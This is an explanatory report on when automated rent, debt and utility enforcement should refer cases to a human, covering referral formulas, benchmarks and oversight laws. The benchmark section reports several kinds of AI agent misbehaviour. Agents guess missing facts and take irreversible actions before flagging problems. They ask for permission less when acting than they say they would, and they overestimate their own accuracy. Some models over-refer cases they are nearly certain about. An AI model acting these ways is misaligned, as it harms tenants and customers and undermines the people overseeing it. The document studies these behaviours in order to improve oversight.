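Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems. The policies assume that people can do this effectively, which Green finds unsupported. The requirement then makes a faulty tool seem legitimate. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can each blame the reviewer, and nobody has to fix the tool. British magistrates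 who approved prepayment warrants in bulk gave energy suppliers this kind of cover.

Green would make institutional oversight the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, produce evidence that any human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

Allegheny County provides a partial answer, because its screeners did catch errors. But the county learned this only through an accidental fault, and Green demands that agencies find out whether reviewers catch errors before relying on them. The result also comes from one office with experienced staff and good records, so it is weak evidence about a manager signing a thousand rent demands.

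Hardship is a stronger reason for individual review, because an institution can't know in advance that a particular tenant will go into hospital. Somebody has to hear about it and have the power to act on it. Testing the software in advance should have caught the errors in Robodebt's averaging and Wells Fargo's handling of legal fees, but it can't replace individual review for facts that never reach the database.

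Institutional oversight can also protect a firm without ensuring that its decisions are right. Weltman had hundreds of written policies, several layers of legal approval and routine audits. These satisfied the judge, though none of them required anyone to check whether a particular debt was valid before the letter went out. Nobody showed that Weltman's letters were wrong, but a firm with worse data could adopt the same policies.

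### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs at least one source of information that the software did not produce. Gulko checked Midland's data only against other Midland data, whereas the Allegheny screeners had heard the call. For the tenant who owes $900, a manager could check the bank's record of incoming payments and read the tenant's recent messages. If the tenant has not replied to anything, someone should phone or visit, because nobody else will provide the tenant's side.

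Reviewers need enough time for the task. Worledge and colleagues' research assistants took an average of 14 minutes to assess a file properly, compared with the court's four. Giving all 30,000 requests 14 minutes each would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000. The extra hours are roughly the work of three full-time employees, a modest cost for a court that size. Reviewing Gulko's 673 complaints at the same pace would have taken about 20 working days. Pressler & Pressler would have needed more lawyers to file so many lawsuits, so proper review would have removed much of what it gained from automation.

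In the Los Angeles experiment, any requirement that a student had not reached after ten minutes counted as satisfied. That was convenient for an experiment, but in a court or a landlord's office the same rule would turn an unfinished review into an approval. The case should instead stay on hold until someone finishes the review.

The reviewer must also be able to stop the action. The Australian officials who reviewed job seekers' penalties lacked this power once they had rejected an excuse. Gulko had it and used it ten times that day. In Allegheny County, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to disregard the "mandatory" label but not to follow it. A county may reasonably prefer unnecessary investigations to missed abuse. For evictions and disconnections, however, going ahead should require the extra approval, so that it takes more effort than waiting.

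Reviewers should not be penalised for stopping a case. Weltman earned a share of what it collected, and Pressler & Pressler told the court that its standard process was the "secret sauce" that let it compete. Employees in such firms may have good reason to fear that careful work will look slow. Ofgem's ban on tying staff incentives to the number of prepayment meters installed removes one such pressure. Managers could also be required to record a reason whether they file or not, since people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result.

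Finally, the organisation has to know how often its reviewers are wrong, and it can't learn this from the rejection rate. Gulko rejected 1.5 per cent of the complaints, which could mean that nearly all were sound or that he noticed only the ones with a warning on the screen. A better test is to plant cases with known errors in the queue and remove them before they do any harm. A reviewer who catches half of all errors has less than one chance in 1,000 of missing ten planted ones in a row, so even a small test will expose someone who approves everything.

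The test should include sound cases too, because reviewers also stop claims that ought to proceed. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 claims should fail outright, as in the Los Angeles audit. A reviewer who performed like the students without the assistant would stop 29 of those 40, but also about 173 sound claims. With the assistant, the reviewer would stop 33 of the 40 and about 86 sound claims. A second reviewer who examined every stopped claim would then have about 119 to read instead of 202. These rates rest on very few defective cases, so a court would need to measure its own.

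## Working out which cases should go to a person

A court can ask its staff to read every request for a default judgment, but a landlord with thousands of accounts in arrears has to decide which ones a manager should review. Engineers faced a similar problem decades ago with machines that recognise patterns such as handwritten numbers.

### Machines that decline to answer

In the standard solution, from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a machine can decline to answer when it is too likely to be wrong and leave the case to someone else. Engineers call this the reject option, meaning that the machine rejects its own answer, not a person's application.

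Suppose a machine reads a digit on a rent cheque and estimates a 55 per cent chance that it is a 1 and a 45 per cent chance that it is a 7. Correcting a misread cheque costs $1, and having a clerk read it costs 20 cents. The machine should pass a cheque to the clerk whenever its chance of error is above 20 per cent, so it should pass on this one, where the chance is 45 per cent.

When software declines to decide more cases, its remaining answers become more accurate but people have more work, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. A vendor can therefore advertise high accuracy on the cases its software decides by referring the hard ones to people. A landlord comparing two products needs to know how many cases each one refers.

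Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for software to decline to decide a case. In an ambiguous case, the data aren't enough to determine the answer, as when two tenants have the same balance and payment history but only one will catch up. A novel case is unlike anything in the data used to build the software, such as a tenant whose rent a charity has just started paying. Software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer in a novel case, so it needs a separate check for novelty.

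Chow's rule also assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed different thresholds for different classes of case.

### Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes

Chow's rule depends only on the machine's chance of error. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which a model either decides a case or passes it to a person, and is trained to get the best results from the two together. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) developed a way to train the predictor together with the part that chooses who decides, so that the choice suits the particular expert.

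The ideal rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) is to defer when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. Software that is 70 per cent likely to be right about a case should decide it if the reviewer would be right 60 per cent of the time. Even at 90 per cent, it should pass the case to a reviewer who would be right 95 per cent of the time, perhaps because that person has spoken to the tenant.

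A reviewer's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy scans in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' software tracks whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right and decides more cases itself when the reviewer makes more mistakes. It beat standard methods in tests with simulated reviewers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models accuracy as a function of the work a person has already done, and sets upper and lower limits on their workload. A landlord can usually do something simpler and delay an eviction filing until the manager is rested.

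These methods learn from past cases in which someone knows the right answer. Landlords rarely have such records, least of all for tenants they have evicted. The methods also typically count every mistake as equally bad, but a wrongful eviction does far more damage than a week's delay.

### A formula for one case

A simpler calculation uses estimates that an organisation can write down and argue about:

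- *p* is the chance that the enforcement step is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong step goes ahead.
- *d* is the chance that a reviewer stops a wrong step.
- *f* is the chance that a reviewer stops a right one.
- *D* is the cost of stopping a right step.
- *c* is the cost of the review.

Without a review, the expected loss is *p·L*. With one, the organisation pays *c*, still suffers *p·(1 − d)·L* from wrong steps that the reviewer misses, and loses *(1 − p)·f·D* by stopping right ones. Referral is worthwhile when those three amounts add up to less than *p·L*, which simplifies to:

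*p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·D*

The left side is the harm that the reviewer can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of preventing it. Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which a case should go to a person:

*p\* = (c + f·D) / (d·L + f·D)*

Suppose half an hour of a manager's time costs $25, and a wrongful eviction does $20,000 of harm. The manager mistakenly stops one in ten correct filings, at a cost of $200 each, about a week's rent for the tenant who owes $900. If the manager also stops 60 per cent of wrong filings, review is worthwhile when the chance that a filing is wrong exceeds 45 / 12,020, or about 0.37 per cent. If the manager approves nearly everything and stops only 5 per cent of wrong filings, that threshold rises to 45 / 1,020, or about 4.4 per cent.

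If the software has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong about a case, the better reviewer would prevent $240 of expected harm at a cost of $44.60, so the software should refer it. The weaker reviewer would prevent only $20 for the same cost, so under the formula the software should not refer it.

A landlord could misuse that result to argue that it should refer fewer cases because its managers catch so little. But the tenant is in as much danger as before. The formula compares only review and going ahead, while the landlord can also decide not to take the step.

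| What happens to a filing with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| It goes ahead without review | $400 |
| The weaker reviewer examines it | $425 |
| The better reviewer examines it | $205 |
| The landlord does not file | $196 |

If review is poor, the landlord should therefore improve it or withhold the step. Withholding costs slightly less than good review here only because stopping a correct filing costs so little. Good review is most valuable when both kinds of mistake are expensive. If stopping a correct filing cost $1,000, because tenants who were never going to pay stayed longer, withholding would cost $980 and good review $283.

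DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a similar rule in *Act or Escalate?*, in which an AI system refers a case when its confidence falls below one minus the ratio of the cost of human labour to the cost of an error. This is the same formula with a reviewer who never makes a mistake. With the eviction figures, the system would refer any case with a chance of error above 0.125 per cent, or one in 800. A landlord using that version would send more cases to the weaker reviewer and wrongly assume they were safe.

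### Choosing the numbers

The result depends heavily on whose losses count. Most of the $20,000 loss falls on the tenant, while the landlord pays for the review and the delay. If the landlord counts only the $500 it expects to lose from a wrongful filing, the referral threshold rises from 0.37 per cent to about 14 per cent, and its software will refer hardly any cases. A regulator or court can lower the threshold by making the landlord pay for more of the harm.

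To estimate *p*, an organisation can audit a random sample of past steps, as PwC did at British Gas, where about one forced prepayment case in ten was wrong. That error rate would be far above either threshold with the eviction figures. If the sample gives a range for *p*, the upper end is safer to use, because an unnecessary review costs $25 and a missed error can cost $20,000.

The sum also shows where review is wasteful. Even if a $30 late fee is certainly wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors prevents an average of only $18 of harm, at a cost of $25. An easy way to cancel the fee would help tenants more.

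The formula is unsuitable for harm that is life-threatening or can't be undone. Someone would have to put a price on a death. If that price were $10 million, the threshold with the better reviewer would be about one in 133,000. No landlord or utility has records good enough to tell such a risk from one ten times smaller, so in practice every case would go to the reviewer, who would still miss 40 per cent of the wrong decisions. These cases need a stop rule, such as Ofgem's for homes with powered medical equipment.

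### What a hardship flag misses

To use the formula, software needs a way to tell risky cases from safe ones. One method is a hardship flag, which the software puts on an account when payment patterns or messages suggest hardship.

Suppose 10,000 accounts are in arrears and 800 of them involve serious hardship. The flag catches half of those 800 and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the other 9,200.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
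|---|---|---|---|
| Serious hardship | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| No serious hardship | 920 | 8,280 | 9,200 |
| Total | 1,320 | 8,680 | 10,000 |

About 70 per cent of the flags are for households that are not in serious hardship, so a manager who works through the flags may start to dismiss the correct ones too. The unflagged accounts are a bigger problem, because 4.6 per cent of those 8,680 households are in serious hardship. If filing against a household in serious hardship would always be wrong, the risk is above even the 4.4 per cent threshold for the weaker reviewer, so the absence of a flag can't justify automatic filing.

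If each review takes half an hour, one person would need about four months to review the flagged accounts and more than two years to review the others. The landlord can avoid most of this work by waiting, because many tenants will pay before the landlord would file. A person can review everyone who remains at that point, flagged or not, and use the flags to offer help earlier.

A more sensitive flag would find more people but create more false alarms. Suppose it caught 80 per cent of the households in hardship and wrongly marked 30 per cent of the other accounts. It would find another 240 households in hardship and require 2,080 more reviews. At $25 a review, each extra household found would cost about $217, which is still small compared with the harm of a wrongful eviction.

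Aid programmes often miss half of the people in need. In *AllotNet*, a paper on software for distributing humanitarian aid, Nowak (2026) collects figures from such programmes. One in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest households missed 53 per cent of those eligible in rural areas. Each of 42 anti-poverty schemes in 25 countries missed at least 44 per cent. Finding poor households differs from spotting hardship among tenants, but both depend on incomplete records.

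An inaccurate score does less damage if the organisation uses it to offer help. For *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024), Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues used records of evictions, neighbourhoods and property owners in St. Louis to predict which buildings would have an eviction filing. They then simulated caseworkers visiting the riskiest buildings. In the same time, the caseworkers reached 8.5 per cent more eviction-prone properties than with the usual neighbourhood visits, and 28 per cent more than by concentrating on buildings with recent evictions.

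A wrong prediction there leads to a wasted visit. The same score would be much more dangerous if a landlord used it to choose whom to evict, partly because its inputs include the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. The score also describes buildings, so it can't show which tenant has lost a job.

### Finding out about hardship

Usually the tenant has to supply the facts that show a case should go to a person. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested how well AI agents handle complaints when customers don't explain everything at once. It used 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints in five service industries, with simulated customers who revealed more or less depending on the agent's replies. The agents did much better when they had all the information from the start. An assistant that only asks when the rent will arrive may get a date and never hear about a tenant's operation.

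The assistant could ask every tenant in arrears about hardship, much as New Jersey's electric utilities must ask their customers about medical equipment. If a tenant doesn't reply, the assistant should not assume that there is no hardship.

Software can also look for signs of hardship in messages. NatWest, a British bank, built a chat agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A second component hands the customer to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line, when it detects signs of vulnerability. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that more than 90 per cent of these hand-offs were appropriate, and that the software made more than 90 per cent of the hand-offs it should have made.

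The test used set trigger phrases, which are easier to detect than hints. "I've been in and out of the Royal since March" may mean a serious illness without containing any of those phrases. Atreya and colleagues also found that automated and human judges agreed only about 60 per cent of the time on whether a conversation showed empathy or might frustrate the customer. These were yes-or-no ratings, so tossing a coin would have matched the human judges about half the time. The system also blocked messages that weren't in English, but in rent collection, difficulty with English should be a reason to bring in a person.

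John McNamara, a former CFPB official who now works for a debt collection technology company, warned on a podcast summarised by National Law Review that software may not recognise when an unusual or colourful remark legally counts as a refusal to pay. He also said AI could check the tone of virtually every call, email and text, whereas collection agencies once sampled a small share.

Reading everything creates a privacy problem, because a collector could use signs of illness to judge when someone is most likely to give in. McNamara advises companies to start with the purpose, identify the risks and only then decide which data they need. To pause an eviction, software needs a record of the hold, its end date and who can lift it, but not a diagnosis. The landlord can keep any medical details in a separate file open only to the reviewer, and exclude them from the collection score.

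### Whether AI agents ask when they should

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 give landlords reason to be cautious about relying on even a capable AI agent to recognise when to ask a person, though newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues gave agents 300 programming and database tasks in which essential information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but they could detect most of the gaps only after starting work. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 per cent of the database tasks. When it had to work out what to ask, it solved 39.3 per cent, the best result of the four models. It resolved 61 per cent of the gaps, and 54 per cent of its questions were relevant.

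GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks and solved 5.3 per cent of the tasks. It tended to guess missing facts. In debt collection, an agent that did this might assume that a tenant who stops replying has no excuse.

Asking too late can be as harmful as not asking. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail. The agent was meant to complete one task in each pair, and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. It had to handle both correctly to score, so an agent that always acted or always refused would get zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 59.5 per cent of pairs. Some agents raised the problem only after taking an irreversible action, such as cancelling a flight before checking whether another was available. An agent that files an eviction and then reports a disputed payment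 would make the same mistake.

Agents may also seem more careful in a test than they are at work. Pochampally (2026) wrote 156 scenarios for *DelegationBench*, in which an agent can act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Ten models first judged a proposed action, and then carried out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when it did the task itself. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the share of cases in which it asked fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor way to predict its behaviour, though the cause of the drop is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways.

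More encouragingly, the same study found that when a written policy determined the right decision, the three models tested on this followed it 97 to 100 per cent of the time. A landlord can therefore write "do not file while a payment is in dispute" instead of telling an agent to use good judgement. The landlord should also build the rule into the filing program, so that the agent can't override it by mistake.

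DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models weigh the harm of an error against the burden of asking a person. Eight models predicted real human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on each prediction or refer it. DiSorbo and Ju estimated that GPT-5-mini would refer half its cases when its accuracy was 53 per cent, so it usually acted even when its predictions were little better than chance. Two other models referred most cases even when they were almost certain to be right. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 per cent of the combinations of model and type of case.

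Telling a model that an error was four times as bad as a referral helped, especially when the model also had more room to reason. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and referring rose from 65 to 87 per cent. DiSorbo and Ju then trained a small model to calculate step by step whether to act or refer, and it made almost no mistakes, even on a type of decision it had not seen in training. But they had supplied the accuracy figure, and without it the model made figures up and its score fell to about 84 per cent. An agent can apply the referral formula reliably only if someone else measures *p*.

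Agents may also have to resist people who want them to decide. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test in which a user asks an AI assistant to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job. In early trials, models consistently left the choice to the user, so the researchers added reasons for the assistant to decide, such as the user's stress. A busy manager could put similar pressure on an agent by telling it to handle the difficult tenants.

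### Bringing in a person early enough

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on hand-offs, which covered 680,676 chats at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to handle every chat themselves or to supervise an AI agent that handled the standard ones. Software could call in the worker when the agent was stuck or the customer was upset, and workers could also step in unprompted.

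When the problem was technical, workers kept service quality close to that of chats handled entirely by people. When the software handed chats to them because a customer was upset, the results were much worse than in comparable human-only chats. These chats took 41 per cent longer, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale, and the share of customers who had to make contact again was six percentage points higher. The workers also wrote less and offered fewer solutions than in other hand-offs.

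Wang and colleagues think timing explains much of this. The software typically detected emotional trouble late in a chat, when workers may have felt it was too late to help. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, and ratings fell by 0.52 points. The experiment did not randomly assign the type of hand-off, so part of the difference may be that the angriest customers had the hardest problems. Still, it makes sense to refer a tenant to a person at the first mention of illness instead of waiting for signs of anger.

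Referring cases early requires staff to handle them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search existing records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing answer, or ask the person. For a landlord, searching the records first would settle many cases, such as a payment that has left the tenant's bank but hasn't reached the ledger.

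The same study notes that the restaurant booking company OpenTable can adjust its agents' referral thresholds when it is short of staff. That may be reasonable for a dinner reservation, but in an eviction it would make a tenant's chance of having a person review the case depend on staffing that week. A landlord with too few reviewers should file fewer cases and keep the same referral threshold.

### A queue that can't reject anyone

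Nowak's humanitarian software follows a stricter rule. It may put people in a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own." The software ranks households and plans how far the budget will go, and a person can veto the result, change the weight given to each criterion and ask why a household ranks where it does. Nowak would let technology move fastest where a mistake leads to a wasted trip, and slowly where someone could lose their aid.

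Software for collecting rent could follow the same rule. It could grant a short extension or cancel a late fee by itself, because a mistake would cost the landlord little. Only a person would be allowed to refuse a request for more time because of hardship, or to approve an eviction filing. EliseAI's assistant, which can automatically decline every promise to pay after a set day of the month, would break this rule if it declined one from a tenant who was in hospital.

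The rule has a loophole when money or staff run out. A household at the bottom of an unfinished queue has in practice been turned down, even though no software rejected it. An organisation has to set a maximum wait and publish how many people exceed it. Nowak accepts that human oversight is no guarantee. The model has so far been trained only on an artificial population, so its tests can't show how the rule works with real families.

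### A referral for one tenant

Suppose the tenant who owes $900 writes to the landlord's assistant at 11 pm on the 10th. She is just out of hospital, and her sick pay will arrive on the 28th. The landlord's software is due to file for eviction on the 15th.

The software should immediately pause the filing, late fees and automatic reminders, and notify any outside firm that files cases for the landlord of the pause. It should then tell the tenant what it has paused and that a person will decide. If the landlord has already gone to court, the message must also warn the tenant that the court's deadlines still apply, because the landlord's software can't suspend them.

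The reviewer then needs the full record, because a summary such as "tenant requests extension" would leave out the most important fact in this case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a hand-off include the original task, what the agent has done so far, the reason for the referral, everything needed to resume the work, and a clearly labelled suggestion. For this tenant, the file would contain her message in her own words, the ledger, the bank's record of payments, any repair requests and anything the assistant had promised.

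The case should go to a named manager who can accept the new date, waive the fees and stop the filing, or to a named deputy when the manager is away. If it goes to a shared inbox, everyone can easily assume that someone else is dealing with it. The tenant should get the manager's name and contact details.

The manager should choose between specific options, such as "accept the 28th", "offer another date" and "file", because a quick yes can be ambiguous. Pochampally's agents went ahead 97.5 per cent of the time after a yes to a simple permission question, but only a third of the time after a yes to a question about timing.

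A deadline of five working days would keep the case from being left undecided. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, lets an agent ask a question with a default answer that applies if nobody replies in time. Here the default must be to keep the hold and pass the case to the manager's superior.

Some tenants may claim hardship just to gain time. At this rent, a week's delay costs the landlord about $210. The landlord can limit each tenant to one automatic hold unless the tenant's circumstances change. The manager can ask for simple evidence, such as a discharge letter with the medical details covered up, but should give the tenant time to get it.

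Finally, the manager records the decision and the reason, and sends both to the tenant. The protocol also has agents record why they referred a case, for example because the evidence was insufficient or the decision was beyond their authority. Too many referrals for the same reason may point to missing information or an unclear policy.

If the manager accepts the 28th, the software enters the new date in the ledger and restarts the reminders from that date. If no payment has arrived by the 29th, the software returns the case to the same manager, who can phone to ask whether the sick pay was late.

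## Laws that require a human decision or access to a person

In most places, landlords can choose whether to send a tenant's case to a manager. Lawmakers who want to require human involvement have created three rights that are easy to confuse: the right to have a person decide before action is taken, the right to have a person review the action afterwards, and the right to talk to a person.

When a tenant or customer has a right to a human decision, software can't take the step alone. The landlord of the tenant just out of hospital could not file on the 15th until a person had considered her case. Under Ofgem's rules on forced prepayment, someone independent must assess the household before the supplier switches the meter. The Australian bill to stop federal agencies automating discretionary judgements would have a similar effect.

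Under a right to human review, software can still act before a person looks at the case. If a landlord's software files for eviction and the tenant objects, a reviewer may later drop the case, but by then the tenant may owe a court fee and have an eviction filing on her record. Unless the law also pauses the case during the review, she could be locked out before the reviewer answers.

A right to talk to a person guarantees a tenant only a conversation. The employee who answers may explain the balance or pass on a message, but an eviction filing will go ahead unless someone with the authority to stop it does.

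### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A notice ending a lease has legal effects, and a court claim for possession of a home would probably be significant enough, but a text reminding someone about the rent would not be.

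Article 22 makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't require this to happen before the decision takes effect, so a tenant whose landlord can use one of these exceptions may get only a review afterwards.

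A landlord in the EU might argue that filing a claim automatically is necessary to perform the lease. The obvious objection is that a person could prepare the same claim. The European Commission has proposed to weaken that objection by stating that an automated decision can be necessary even if a human could have made it. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, considers this the most useful clarification in the Commission's rewrite of Article 22. In a May 2026 draft, the member states' governments moved the clarification from the binding text to an explanatory passage.

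The governments agreed their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until a new law passes.

A landlord can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software decides. Guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A manager who signs 1,000 rent demands in a few minutes would struggle to meet that standard.

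### When a score counts as the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

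The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

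The CJEU was worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling also describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person affected never invokes it, which matters for tenants who don't know that software scored them.

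Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, noted that whether a credit score could be a decision was less clear than whether the other conditions were met. The judges relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved, so a score that lenders often disregard might fall outside the ruling.

Suppose a European landlord used software that files for eviction automatically when a tenant's risk score is high, as EvictSync's can. The filing would be automated, so the tenant would not need the SCHUFA ruling. The ruling would matter if a manager approved each case but almost always followed the score. The tenant would then need the landlord's records, because a single approval doesn't show how often managers disagree with the software.

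### Britain moves from prohibition to review

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the British version. Organisations can now let software make most significant decisions on its own, provided they tell the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Most tenants used to have a right to a human decision, with some exceptions, and now have a right to human review instead.

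The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a manager who approves a filing without reading it should not count as the decision-maker. The Act matters less for forced prepayment, because Ofgem's stricter rules still apply.

Tighter limits remain for automated decisions based on sensitive information, including health data, and EU law has similar limits. These protect people from software that uses an illness against them. But software that files a claim based only on the balance owed, without considering illness, is subject to the looser rules.

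### Article 14 and the uses it leaves out

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must build each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

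Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not give a borrower the right to have a person decide their application. A bank could comply with it and still let software refuse loans, if trained staff monitor the software and can intervene. The borrower would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR for human intervention in their own case.

An annex to the AI Act lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding who gets essential public benefits, reducing or reclaiming those benefits, and helping courts research and interpret facts and law. The annex covers energy supply only in connection with safety equipment, so it generally excludes software that bills customers or selects them for disconnection.

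Private eviction and rent-collection software is not on the list either. A landlord's score for predicting late rent might count as an assessment of creditworthiness, but a program that fills in court forms would not. Software that only applies rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. Robodebt's averaging would probably have been excluded for this reason, even though reclaiming benefits is a listed use. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't have this gap because it covers any automated processing of personal data.

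Creditors now have more time to prepare than under the original Act. Duties for the listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, but Barczentewicz reports that the EU institutions agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products now begin on 2 August 2028. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the formal adoption of the AI changes to 29 June 2026.

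### California's right to reach a person

California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (Assembly Bill 1609) creates a right to talk to a person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers businesses that provide goods and services to Californians and have more than $500 million in annual nationwide revenue.

According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a company must offer a simple way to request a human agent during its regular business hours, on every channel it uses for customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. After the customer reaches an agent, the company must also try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form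 or voicemail.

A company can't claim that its chatbot is human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. This rule could cover emails like those Olivia reportedly sent to Laura Mack, if a large company sent them in California.

Under the Act's enacted text, a company faces a fine of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, so ten violations could cost $95,000. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* gives both amounts in the article, but its summary lists only a fine of up to $5,000 per violation. The Act doesn't specify whether each customer who can't reach an agent counts as a separate violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $10,000 fine is 0.002 per cent of that revenue.

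Only public prosecutors can enforce the Act directly. The National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* suggests that customers might still sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. They would have to show that they had lost money or property, which is difficult if they lost only time waiting on hold.

Several of the Act's exclusions affect people in arrears. Telephone and water companies are exempt for services that comply with certain state rules, but electricity and gas suppliers are not. A grid emergency or a safety shutoff can excuse an electricity company that fails to answer in time. Consumer reporting agencies, which normally include tenant-screening companies, are also exempt. A tenant who finds an old eviction filing in a screening report therefore can't use the Act to reach a person who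 could correct it, though federal law lets them dispute the entry.

It is less clear how the Act applies to landlords. Most are too small to be covered, and a large landlord may own each building through a separate company. The Act doesn't specify whether to add those companies' revenues together. Its definition of services covers anything for which a customer makes recurring payments but doesn't mention rent.

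### The case for the Act and the objections

Rick Chavez Zbur, the assembly member who wrote the bill, introduced it with a warning about the serious consequences when people can't reach a person about housing, utilities or health care (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). He also had a personal reason for the bill. TecnoAndroid's *California, legge anti chatbot* describes how a pharmacy kept him on hold for more than four hours while he was trying to get medicine for his elderly mother. He drove there, still on hold, to show staff that nobody was answering.

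A regional branch of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff, officially sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes unions' argument that chatbots get stuck in loops and fail on complicated problems. The unions also have an interest in protecting jobs. The committee cited a survey of 594 consumers, 81 per cent of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Fewer than a third of that group would wait more than five minutes, while the Act allows a wait of 15 minutes.

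The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an earlier draft that required connection to a person within five minutes. It argued that companies use chatbots partly because demand varies, and that a fixed limit would force them to hire more agents for the busiest times. The final Act addresses much of this objection through its longer limit, appointment option and good-faith standard.

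The Reason Foundation also objected that the draft did not require companies to record their response times, so prosecutors would have to prove violations from customers' complaints. This objection still applies because the final Act doesn't require such records either, and legislators removed a duty to maintain a complaints process. New York City proposed a rule in October that addresses this problem. According to PYMNTS, it would require companies to keep records of automated interactions for three years and offer a single button or command for reaching a person.

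The think tank would prefer to judge companies by whether they resolve customers' problems, whether a person or a machine does it. That standard would work for a misdirected parcel, but in rent collection the landlord and tenant may disagree about whether a problem has been resolved. If an assistant declines a tenant's request for more time and closes the conversation, the case is resolved from the landlord's side, and a regulator would need to count the tenant's unanswered hardship as a failure.

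CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) warned of significant costs and possibly worse service, and in September the business group asked Newsom to veto the bill. According to TecnoAndroid, it argued that companies should instead have to bring in a person only when necessary. Under that rule, a company's own software would often decide whether a person was necessary.
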